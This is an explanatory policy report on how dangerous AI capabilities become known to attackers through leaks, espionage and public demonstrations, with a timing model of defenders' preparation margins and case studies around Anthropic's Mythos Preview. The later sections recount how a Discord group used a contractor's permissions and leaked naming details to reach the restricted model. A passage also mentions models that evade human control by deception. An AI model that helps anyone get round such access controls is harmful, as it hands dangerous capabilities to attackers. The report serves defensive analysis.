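# How a dangerous AI capability becomes publicly known: leaks, espionage and public demonstrations of deployed models

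## Knowing about a capability and having access to it

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI model that can cause serious harm and often also serves defence. The usual example is finding software flaws, which attackers can use to break in and maintainers can repair. When a new model turns out to have such an ability, the people who can limit the harm need time to prepare. They have more time if attackers do not yet know of the ability or cannot yet use it. Attackers can learn of it through a leak, spying, an ordinary user's post or the developer's own warning, and these routes differ a good deal in what they reveal.

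The term has no settled definition. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, took theirs from a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, which covered high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to obtain biological or nuclear weapons, that automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, or that evade human control by deception. Many of the experts they interviewed found such wording too vague. A company unsure of what counts may send the authorities too many reports to avoid liability, or hold back for fear that a report falls outside legal protection. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, had already called AI dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence, and gave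 software that looks for vulnerabilities as an example.

### A cyber example and a biological one

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026), and said it did not plan to make the model generally available because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company had already used it to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic staff counted how often a model could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into a working attack. An earlier Claude model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The ability came with general gains in coding and reasoning,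 which also made the model better at patching flaws.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a separate test in which the model attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

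In biology, the comparable tools design proteins. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes designed proteins that capture a dangerous agent so a test can detect it, and others that bind to a virus and might serve as treatments. The same models could help someone create new toxins. In *When AI Meets Biology*, Microsoft reported computer-based studies in which such tools generated altered versions of dangerous proteins, including ricin, that got past the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order. The researchers delayed publication until a fix was in wide use.

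Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview on its own servers and choose who used it. But most biological AI tools are open-weight models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so anyone can download their parameters, or weights, and run them. Once such a tool is released, its developer cannot take it back, and defence has to happen elsewhere, for instance at the company that receives the DNA order.

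### What defenders do with a warning

Defenders are those who can reduce the harm. O'Brien and colleagues include government agencies responsible for a particular risk, AI developers, and other organisations such as cyber defence teams, DNA-synthesis companies, universities and firms that rent out computing power.

For software, the main task is to find flaws before attackers do and patch them, if possible with the same model that prompted the concern. This is slow. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. One reason was that human specialists checked the most serious reports before passing them on.

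DNA-synthesis companies compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and check the customer's identity and whether the stated purpose is plausible, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains. A warning about a dangerous AI capability lets them improve the comparison before someone exploits its gaps.

Developers can restrict who uses a model, how often and for what, or withdraw it. Governments can test similar models, warn allies, collect intelligence on foreign programmes and tighten export controls. Some of these steps take days and others take years, which is why it matters so much how soon attackers catch up.

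### Awareness and access

O'Brien and colleagues argue that countermeasures arrive in time only if attackers lack awareness of the capability, access to it, or both while defenders work. Attackers have awareness if they know, or have good reason to believe, that the capability exists, and they have access if they can use a model that has it. Deliberate misuse requires both. (For AI systems that might escape human control, O'Brien and colleagues add the further condition that security must be good enough to contain the system.) The defenders' margin is the date on which attackers can first use the capability minus the date on which defenders are ready, so it is negative if attackers get there first.

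In the paper's invented cyber scenario, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. It tells the government and helps agencies find and patch the flaws. A rival state builds a similar model a year later, but its attacks achieve very little. The rival was always going to gain access to the capability, but the delay gave the agencies enough time to patch the flaws first.

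In April 2026, anyone who followed the news knew about Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but only its launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and some 40 other organisations could use it. Anthropic wrote that such capabilities would soon spread. On the day of the announcement, Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for restricted release.

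People can also have access to a capability without knowing about it, which is easier to overlook. Customers or the public can already use a deployed model, but its developers do not always know what it can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that unexpected capabilities often come to light only after release. Researchers discovered that one system gave out bomb-making instructions when users put the request in an unusual form, but by then the system was already public. In a case like that, an attacker lacks only knowledge of the capability, which a single post can provide.

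A developer that hosts its own model can cut off a user's access to a dangerous capability, but nobody can make an attacker forget that the capability exists. That knowledge also tends to weaken the barrier to access, because it gives the attacker a reason to steal the model, recruit someone who can use it, or build another.

Knowing about a capability and having access to it do not guarantee harm. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) uses voice cloning to trace how a new technique comes to be regularly misused. A scammer who learns about voice cloning may still have to convince a superior that it is worth the cost. Then someone has to turn it into a usable tool, and the results have to be good enough to continue. By 2019, Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in a video, had existed for three years, but no one had made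 it into an easy-to-use product.

That delay was a real protection in 2019, but it is probably much weaker when the model supplies the skill. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way into a piece of software and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that wider access to a technology is hard to undo, an effect they call the access ratchet.

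### Where the list of routes comes from

O’Brien and colleagues name several routes by which outsiders become aware of a capability:

- a leak, in which confidential information leaves an organisation without its approval, by mistake or by an insider's choice;
- espionage, the covert collection of such information for a rival or a state;
- a public demonstration, meaning a post, video or article that shows what a deployed model can do.

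People gain access to a capability in different ways from how they learn about it. Someone may steal and copy the weights, a developer may publish them too early, or a company may give an untrustworthy employee more permission than the job requires. In the longer run, other developers train models that are as good or better, as techniques spread and computing gets cheaper. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, can also pass on part of a capability without any theft of weights. Besides learning of a capability through leaks, espionage and public demonstrations, attackers can infer it from an incident, an official warning, or a developer's sudden silence.

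*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* is a policy proposal based on desk research and interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. The interviews served mainly to test and revise the recommendations, and the paper did not measure the routes. It lists them in two sentences, with no cases and no estimate of which route is common or which loses defenders the most time. IAPS, the institute that published the paper, says its scope is US companies, US law and the US government. The distinction between awareness and access is logically sound without this evidence, but the listed routes are only plausible and need evidence from elsewhere.

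As a remedy, they propose an office that receives reports of dangerous capabilities and passes them to defenders before the public hears. They modelled it on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of telling those who can fix a software flaw before everyone else. Such arrangements usually involve an embargo, an agreed period in which the people told keep the matter confidential.

### Four things that can become known

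When attackers "find out" about a capability, they may learn that it exists, how strong it is or how its developer achieved it, or they may get the model itself. The Mythos announcement revealed that the capability existed and gave figures for its strength, but the training methods and weights stayed inside the company.

People can know that a capability exists for months before they know how strong it is. In June 2026, Epoch AI was still compiling the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), because sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated them. Some of them pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. An attacker with only this evidence knows where to look but not how much money is worth spending on the search.

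Knowing how someone obtained a capability can mean knowing the model's design, data and training techniques, or knowing how a user drew a hidden ability out of the finished model. The first kind of knowledge is useful mainly to people with the means to train a model, while anyone with an account can use the second. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities may be sensitive to share.

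The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a vocabulary for such differences well before any of these models existed. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk of harm that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information. He sorted these hazards partly by what passes from one person to another:

- In a *data hazard* the danger lies in specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
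- In an *idea hazard* a general idea is enough, without the details. Sometimes the mere demonstration that a thing is possible makes it likelier that someone will replicate it, and the nuclear bomb is his example here too.
- In an *attention hazard* the facts are already public, and the harm comes from pointing at them. An adversary has countless ways to do damage and must search for the good ones; public discussion of one option shortens the search.

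News that a capability exists is an idea hazard in this scheme, while the recipe and the weights are data hazards. Information about the capability's strength fits less neatly, but it is mostly an attention hazard, because it helps an attacker choose which of many known possibilities to pursue. Attention can also grow without any new facts, as when another article about a model reaches a criminal who missed the earlier ones.

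Ovadya and Whittlestone adapted Bostrom's scheme to machine learning and added a *product hazard*, software that someone can use directly for harm. They added it because a finished product helps people with almost no skill, data helps people with some, and attention matters most for people who had not realised that the technology could serve them. This is a good argument for distinguishing the recipe from the model, even though Bostrom puts both under data.

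The time it takes to get from an idea to a working model also varies. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2018 that other researchers reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks. But papers in the field often came with source code, and copying an algorithm takes much less computing power than training a large model.

A developer can, to a degree, release one kind of information and hold back the rest. O'Brien and colleagues want reports to defenders to leave out model architecture, datasets, and training and fine-tuning techniques, because defenders can act without these details and thieves would want them. Microsoft and its partners sorted their data and code into tiers by hazard and let vetted researchers apply for access.

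Knowing that a capability exists can still lead to wider access, however. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents a formal model, without data, of a warning that certifies only that a danger exists. A competitor can still infer that the project behind the warning is probably advanced, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. Under some conditions, the competitor responds by speeding up its own research. If it develops the same capability, attackers have another place from which they might get it. Bostrom uses the term *signaling hazard* for cases like this, in which an act reveals a hidden quality of the person who performs it.

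### The routes side by side

The entries below follow from the definitions above and not from counted cases. "Method" stands for how someone obtained the capability.

| Route | Who learns | What they learn | Do defenders notice? | Does access come with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental leak | Whoever comes across the material, often the public | Existence; sometimes strength or method | Usually, once the material circulates | Only if the weights leak |
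| Deliberate leak | The recipients an insider chooses | Existence and strength; method if documents go too | Mainly if a recipient publishes | Only if the insider hands over weights or login details |
| Espionage | One state or rival | Any of the four | Often not | Only if the spies copy the model or gain use of it |
| Public demonstration of a deployed model | Everyone | Existence, some idea of strength, sometimes the user's method | Yes, but no earlier than attackers | Users had it already |
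| Official warning | Everyone | Existence and claimed strength | Yes, and some may hear beforehand | No |
| Incident or silence | Close observers | Existence, by inference | Uncertain | No |
| Open-weight release | Everyone | The model itself; existence and strength once someone tests it | The release, yes; the capability, perhaps not | Yes, for good |

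## How each route changes the time defenders have

Attackers who learn of a capability early may still have to wait for a model that has it before they can use it. Some routes, such as a leak to the press, also alert defenders, who can then start work sooner. Defenders' preparation time is the time between when they learn of the capability and when attackers can first use it. Comparing this interval across routes shows which ones shorten it, and by how much.

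Researchers who study software flaws have long worked this way. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a framework with nine dates in the life of a flaw, from its introduction to the day an organisation installs the fix. The time between two of these dates can show, for example, how quickly the vendor responded. The framework's designers illustrated it with flaws whose history they knew directly, and noted that software companies and the bodies that coordinate disclosure rarely publish this information.

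The timing model below applies the same idea to an AI capability. It does not come from the literature, and all its figures are invented. It can show how the dates interact, but not how many days defenders would lose to a real leak.

### The model

Day 0 is the day the developer finishes the AI model. The arithmetic needs three dates and two delays:

- *a* is the day attackers become aware of the capability.
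- *g* is the number of days they then need to get access by their own efforts, for instance by stealing the model or building one.
- *o* is the day access arrives anyway, because the developer releases the model or someone else releases an equivalent.
- *d* is the day defenders hear of the capability.
- *r* is the number of days defenders need to get ready.

Attackers get access on day *a* + *g* or on day *o*, whichever comes first. They also cannot deliberately misuse a capability they do not know about, so an attack cannot come before day *a*. The first day on which an attack is possible is therefore

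A = max(*a*, min(*a* + *g*, *o*))

Defenders are ready on day *d* + *r*, which makes their margin

A − (*d* + *r*)

### A worked example

Suppose defenders need 90 days (*r* = 90). Attackers who know of the capability need 120 days to get hold of it (*g* = 120), and an equivalent model comes out on day 150 whatever they do (*o* = 150). The developer tells a few defenders on day 10 and everyone else on day 60. If nothing leaks, attackers first hear of the capability when the equivalent model appears.

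| What happens | Attack possible from | Margin of the few told on day 10 | Margin of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | Day 150 | +50 | 0 |
| Public leak on day 20 | Day 140 | +40 | +30 |
| Spy learns on day 20 that the capability exists | Day 140 | +40 | −10 |
| Spy takes the model on day 20 (*g* = 5) | Day 25 | −75 | −125 |
| Model deployed on day 0, ability first shown on day 30 | Day 30 | −90 (nobody hears early) | −90 |

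With no leak, the first group of defenders is ready on day 100 and the rest on day 150, just as an attack becomes possible. After a public leak on day 20, attackers start work at once and succeed on day 140, ten days earlier. But the other defenders also read about the leak, so they are ready on day 110.

A spy who learns only that the capability exists brings the attack forward by the same ten days, but this time most defenders know nothing until day 60 and finish ten days too late. A spy who copies the model needs only five days to get it running. By then the first group has had 15 days to prepare, and the rest have not heard of the problem.

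The last row works differently because customers have had access since day 0, so *o* = 0. Only ignorance held attackers back, and the demonstration ends it for attackers and defenders on the same day. The defenders are late by the whole of *r*. (This assumes that access stays open after the post appears.)

### What a day of secrecy is worth

In the example, attackers who learn of the capability from day 30 to day 150 gain nothing, since they cannot finish their own efforts before the equivalent model comes out. Those who learn of it sooner gain one day for each day before day 30, up to 30 days if they knew from the start. Stealing the model gains them 125 days.

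Hiding the existence of a capability can still be worthwhile. The loss is small here because attackers need almost as long to get the capability themselves as they would have to wait for the equivalent model. If that model were two years away (*o* = 730), the same spy's report on day 20 would bring the attack forward by 590 days. A developer far ahead of its rivals therefore protects much more by keeping quiet than one whose rivals are close behind.

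For a deployed model, each day of secrecy adds a day to defenders' margin, provided they are already at work. Suppose they need 90 days to prepare, and a researcher privately tells them on day 0 what the model can do. If someone posts the discovery on day 30, the defenders' margin is −60 days. If the post comes on day 60, the margin is −30 days, and on day 90 it is zero. But if defenders first learn of the capability from the post, they are 90 days behind whenever it appears.

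### Public leaks also warn defenders

After a public leak, attackers and previously uninformed defenders start on the same day. If the attackers succeed before day *o*, those defenders have a margin of *g* − *r*, or 30 days in the example. If attackers needed only 60 days to get access, the defenders' margin would be −30 days, worse than the zero they would have had without a leak. Defenders the developer told on day 10 learn nothing new and lose ten days. A public leak can therefore do less good when the developer has already shared its warning more widely.

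*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* uses a two-by-two grid to compare how much disclosure helps attackers, by revealing something they would otherwise have missed, with how much it helps defenders, by teaching them the fix or alerting more of them. It doesn't estimate when these effects occur. A public leak can have both effects, but a spy's secret report only helps attackers.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI research. They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether defenders already know of the problem, and how hard it is to spread a solution. These questions correspond roughly to *o*, *d* and *r*. They also point out that publication most helps attackers who have enough skill to use a finding but not enough to make it themselves. The most capable attackers would have found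 it anyway, and the least capable cannot do much with it.

A public leak may shorten *r* as well. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that public disclosure of a software flaw raised the chance of a patch at any given moment nearly two and a half times. In an earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), they estimated that instant disclosure sped up patches by almost 29 days. If the leak in the example cut *r* by 29 days, the later group's margin would rise from 30 days to 59. But the effect may well be smaller for a government agency that has just heard what a new AI model can do, because a vendor with one flaw to fix has a simpler task.

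### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the lag between the most advanced models and those that are widely available. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. She suggests, for example, screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and helping infrastructure operators rework their security.

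Toner's case for buffers starts from the observation that any given level of AI performance rapidly gets cheaper once someone has reached it, even as the most advanced models get more expensive to train. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Keeping a given capability away from terrorists for good would require watching more and more people, and would still fail. Toner still favours short delays, because they lengthen the buffer.

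She also proposes lengthening it by foreseeing a capability earlier, for instance through trials of how much a model helps people make biological weapons. In the timing model, this makes *d* earlier, and *d* is negative if defenders start before the AI model exists. If they began 60 days before day 0, their margin in the deployed-model case would be zero instead of −90 days.

The buffer is *o* − *d*, and without a leak the margin is *o* − *d* − *r*. In the example, the buffer is 140 days for the first group and 90 for everyone else, who need all 90. Ee and Kraprayoon, who both worked with O'Brien on the proposal for coordinated disclosure, warn in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that a buffer gives defenders time but not a plan for using it. They compare a wasted buffer to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for two years. When the policy ended, a wave of deaths followed because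 the vaccines were less potent than Western ones and many elderly people had not taken them.

### Why access arrives anyway

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer an account of what sets *o*. In their model, an AI system's performance *p* depends on the money *i* that a developer spends on computing for training:

*p* = *f*(*i*)

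The function *f* combines how much computing a dollar buys with how well the training algorithms use it. Because both improve over time, each year the same budget buys a better model (the *performance effect*) and a given level of performance costs less (the *access effect*). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and eventually by individuals, so *o* is a different date for each kind of attacker. Pilz and colleagues call the time between a capability's discovery and its spread to malicious actors a critical period, and argue that protective measures depend on its length.

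The performance effect gives defenders some help because, by the time others can train a dangerous model, the leading developers should have a better one. They could use it to find software flaws before attackers exploit them with the weaker model. This may not work in biology, where even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. The advantage also shrinks if better models of a given technology are no longer much more useful.

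Pilz and colleagues' curves are only illustrations, so they show the order of events but not the dates. The basic model assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that espionage and the release of weights break this assumption, because they let someone with a small budget use a model that only a large developer could have trained. This is why the theft in the worked example takes so much more time away from defenders than the spy's report does.

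CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, estimates that open-weight models lag restricted ones by six months, and Ee and Kraprayoon estimate about eight. If *o* were 180 or 240 days in the worked example, a spy's report on day 20 would bring the attack forward by 40 or 100 days. Even with a lag this short, news alone that a capability exists could shorten defenders' time by months, provided attackers can act on it faster than open models catch up.

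Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think restrictions can give defenders a few extra months at most (*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Knight First Amendment Institute). They conclude that governments should focus on resilience, such as security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids. They add that a single breakthrough in cheap training could undo a policy that relies on restricting access. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues likewise expect control over the spread of AI to become less feasible as the number of developers grows (*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024).

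This is a good argument for working on *r*, but delay still has value. A few months may be enough for defenders who need 90 days, though many need much longer. Toner herself thinks a buffer could prove too short, and gives the example of a new technique that suddenly makes models already in wide use much better at hacking. The buffer would then be close to zero, as in the last row of the table.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

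The model treats attackers as one group with one value of *g*, but a state may be able to steal an AI model that a criminal gang can only wait for. A public leak alerts both, but barely changes the gang's plans until day *o*. Even for a single state, the dates are uncertain. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China either already has models with cyber capabilities like those of the leading US models or will have them in slightly less than a year. Depending on where in that range the true date falls, a defender's margin could be comfortable or negative.

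Attackers also do not always strike on the first possible day, so a defender who finishes late may still be in time against a slow one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that patient attackers can wait for good conditions, study a target and learn from failed attempts. It cites data in which intruders stayed inside networks for a week or less in about 42% of intrusions and for more than six months in about 12%.

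*r* is harder to estimate than a round 90 days suggests. CyberScoop reported on a study by the telecommunications company Verizon of flaws that a US government catalogue lists as known to be exploited, which organisations have strong reason to fix urgently. In 2025, more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that between 60% and 70% of the flaws were still open after a week, however mature the organisation.

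AI may shorten *r* less than hoped. *After Cheap Discovery* argues that writing the patch is a small part of the job, and that the expensive parts are checking what else it might break, scheduling its release and getting customers to upgrade. The costs seem to lie there, but no published breakdown confirms it. However, Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that since the announcement of Mythos Preview, faster discovery of flaws has not led to faster fixing. Hospitals and water utilities also lack specialist staff, and Ee and Kraprayoon note that training them could take years. For these defenders *r* is longer than any of the buffers above, so a leak that takes away ten days hardly changes their position.

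Readiness is also gradual. If protection grows evenly over the 90 days, then in the case where the spy learns only that the capability exists, the later group misses its deadline by ten days but is already 89% protected when an attack becomes possible. When the spy takes the model, the first group is about one-sixth protected and the others have not started. Both cases have negative margins, but the second would probably lead to much more damage.

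Some weaknesses have no practical fix. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system. Some viruses are also hard to vaccinate against. In such cases, keeping the capability from attackers can delay the harm, but defenders may never be ready.

Finally, attackers may try harder once they know they can succeed, so *g* can depend on how they found out. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that disclosing software flaws in full, rather than in a limited way, made attacks spread faster and raised the risk of a first attack. If news of an AI capability had a similar effect, and the public leak in the example led attackers to spend enough to cut *g* from 120 days to 80, they could attack from day 100. The two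 groups' margins would then fall from +40 to 0 and from +30 to −10.

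## Accidental and deliberate leaks

Many leaks at AI companies start in ordinary office tools rather than on the servers that hold the models. Someone leaves a draft where the public can find it, or shares code with a password still in it. Other leaks start with an insider who decides that outsiders ought to know something. Accidentally leaked material reaches whoever finds it, but an insider chooses the audience and so has some control over whether it includes defenders.

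### How accidents happen

Some website software gives every uploaded file a public address unless the user marks it private. If an employee forgets the setting, anyone who knows how to request the draft from the server can read it, even though no page links to it. Beatrice Nolan's Fortune article *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026) lists similar slips at other companies. In 2018, for example, a file on Apple's website revealed the names of new iPhones hours before their launch. Nolan adds that AI coding tools now make such material easier to find, because they can write scripts that search an entire file store for revealing names.

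Companies also accidentally release secrets inside their products. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released an update of its programming assistant, Claude Code, with a file that exposed the program's source code. Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026) counts 512,000 lines and attributes the leak to one missing line in a configuration file. People copied the code thousands of times within hours. The weights stayed private, since this code only directs the model's work, but CPO Magazine points out that competitors could analyse the code and build their own versions. Of the four things that can become known, the leak revealed part of the method.

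An exposed credential can be more serious because it may give access to a model. Programs connect to an AI model with a key, a string of characters that works like a password, and developers sometimes publish code that still contains one. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, reported two cases at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. An employee's key was exposed on the code-sharing site GitHub for two months and could have let anyone query private models. These included unreleased versions of the chatbot Grok, according to BeyondMachines. In July 2025, a US government employee published a key to more than four dozen xAI models.

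SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) reports that the security company Wiz checked 50 leading AI companies and found working keys or other credentials on GitHub from 65% of them. A Wiz researcher says in ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* that some of these could have exposed private models. The 65% covers credentials of every kind, so the share of companies whose unreleased models were accessible to outsiders is probably much smaller.

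Contractors are another weak point. AI developers pay outside firms to produce training data and test models, and these firms learn some of the developers' secrets. One such firm, Mercor, works for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that connects applications to AI services, and that Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. An extortion gang claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, which unconfirmed reports said included details of customers' secret projects. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The hackers acted deliberately, but for Mercor's customers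 the effect was much like an accident, because compromised software that they did not control had put their secrets at risk.

Unreleased models also leave traces in apps and on public test sites. In spring 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, found a strong one named "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". An OpenAI researcher confirmed in May that it was a version of GPT-4o, which the company had just announced. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, a thin account from the investment site Value the Markets, describes a later slip in which an internal menu of OpenAI models briefly went live and developers tried GPT-5.5 before its release. Such traces show that a model exists and let a few people try it, but a handful of answers is weak evidence of how well it can do something like attack a company network.

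### The Claude Mythos leak

On 26 March 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. Many were discarded images and logos for its blog. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that they also included a plan for a retreat for European chief executives and a draft post announcing a model called Claude Mythos. Security researchers Roy Paz of LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge reviewed the material.

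In the draft, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training the model, which belonged to a new tier above Opus, previously its largest. The model scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic described it as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and expected a wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. It planned to release the model first to a small group of customers and to give organisations early access so they could strengthen their code. The model was expensive to run, and Quartz noted that Anthropic had not yet scheduled a public launch.

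A reader of the draft therefore learned that the capability existed, roughly how strong Anthropic believed it to be, and how the company planned to release it. Fortune's account of the draft mentions no training methods or test scores, and the weights were not in the store. The count of working Firefox attacks, which made the claim of strength much more concrete, came only with the official announcement.

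Anthropic closed the store after Fortune contacted it, and blamed human error in the settings of its website software. It played down the files as early drafts but confirmed that it was testing a model with "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity". That confirmation probably mattered as much as the draft, because attackers must believe a capability exists to be aware of it. An attacker who finds an unpublished post on a server cannot be sure that the model exists or that the final version will make the same claims. The statement gave attackers good reason to believe at least the main point.

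The leak was less surprising than it would have been a year earlier. In February 2026, OpenAI had classified one of its models, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "high capability" in cybersecurity, the first time it had given a model that rating. Anthropic had acknowledged that Opus 4.6 could find unknown flaws in software that companies were using. Attackers who followed the field already knew that models were getting better at cyber tasks, but they learned from the draft that the next improvement was large and that a developer had already achieved it.

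Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the leak brought general awareness forward by 12 days. The timing model from the previous section shows what this could have changed. Suppose that, without the leak, attackers and uninformed defenders would both have started on the day of the announcement, day *a*. Those defenders would then have had a margin of

min(*a* + *g*, *o*) − (*a* + *r*)

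With the leak, both sides start 12 days sooner:

min(*a* − 12 + *g*, *o*) − (*a* − 12 + *r*)

If attackers can get the capability on their own before day *o*, the 12 days cancel out and the margin stays the same. If they have to wait for an equivalent model anyway, the defenders gain 12 days. Only defenders whom Anthropic had already told can lose time, at most 12 days.

This calculation slightly overstates the leak's benefit, because it assumes that defenders could do as much with the draft as with the announcement. The draft didn't describe specific flaws to fix or give anyone access to a model that could find them. A hospital that read about it could install its routine updates sooner, but could do little else. Attackers couldn't do much with the draft either, unless they could steal or train a model.

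Fortune also did not say when the files first became accessible. Someone else may have found them earlier and kept quiet. If so, the leak would have worked like successful espionage, with no warning to defenders until Fortune published.

### How separate leaks add up

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private Discord channel began using it without permission. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed this two weeks later. The group hunts for information about unreleased models. It gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), so the access itself is well supported.

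Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's report at length on how several disclosures together helped a group reach the model. One person had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them. The group guessed the new model's location from Anthropic's practices with earlier models, details of which had been exposed in the Mercor breach.

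None of this looks alarming by itself. Evaluators need permission to use models, and knowing how a company names its models is no use to someone without an account. A security team that judged the Mercor data on its own might well have seen no danger to Mythos. The danger came from a person who already had an evaluator's access and learned the naming habits from the leaked Mercor data.

Bloomberg's source said that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause harm. It had tried tasks such as building simple websites and had avoided questions about cybersecurity, partly so that Anthropic would not notice. It also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. The source, who was the person with the contractor's permission, had an obvious interest in making the affair sound harmless. The demonstration proved that the group could use Mythos, but not what its members had done with it.

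The access lasted at least two weeks, from 7 April to Bloomberg's report on 21 April. Two days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Landymore, in *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Dangerous New Mythos AI*, wrote that the company had found no evidence of unauthorised access to Mythos at all, which goes further than the statement in other outlets. Since Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", it may have learned of the access from journalists, as it had learned of the open data store in March.

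The group had access less than a day after the official announcement. If its members had been criminals, any organisation that began preparing on 7 April would have been exposed to attack for almost all the time it needed to prepare. The hobbyists also had Mythos before CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency (Tech Brew, 2026).

David Lindner, the head of information security at the company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that something of the kind "was bound to happen". Anthropic had given the model to some 40 companies, where thousands of people probably had access, and each additional defender made a leak likelier. If each of *n* people leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

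1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With an invented *p* of one in a thousand, the chance is about 10% for 100 people and 86% for 2,000. In reality, people's actions are not independent, and most people never touch the relevant settings. But the formula shows why a developer cannot give every defender access to the model and expect it to stay within that group. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model if a random Discord group could get it. That is a guess, and the Discord case is weak evidence for it because the group depended on one member's legitimate permission.

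The remedy is mostly ordinary security work. *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), by IANS, a firm that advises security teams, stresses that the group used well-known techniques and that AI companies' suppliers need closer scrutiny. For instance, a developer can give contractors access to one named model at a time and look for use that does not fit their work.

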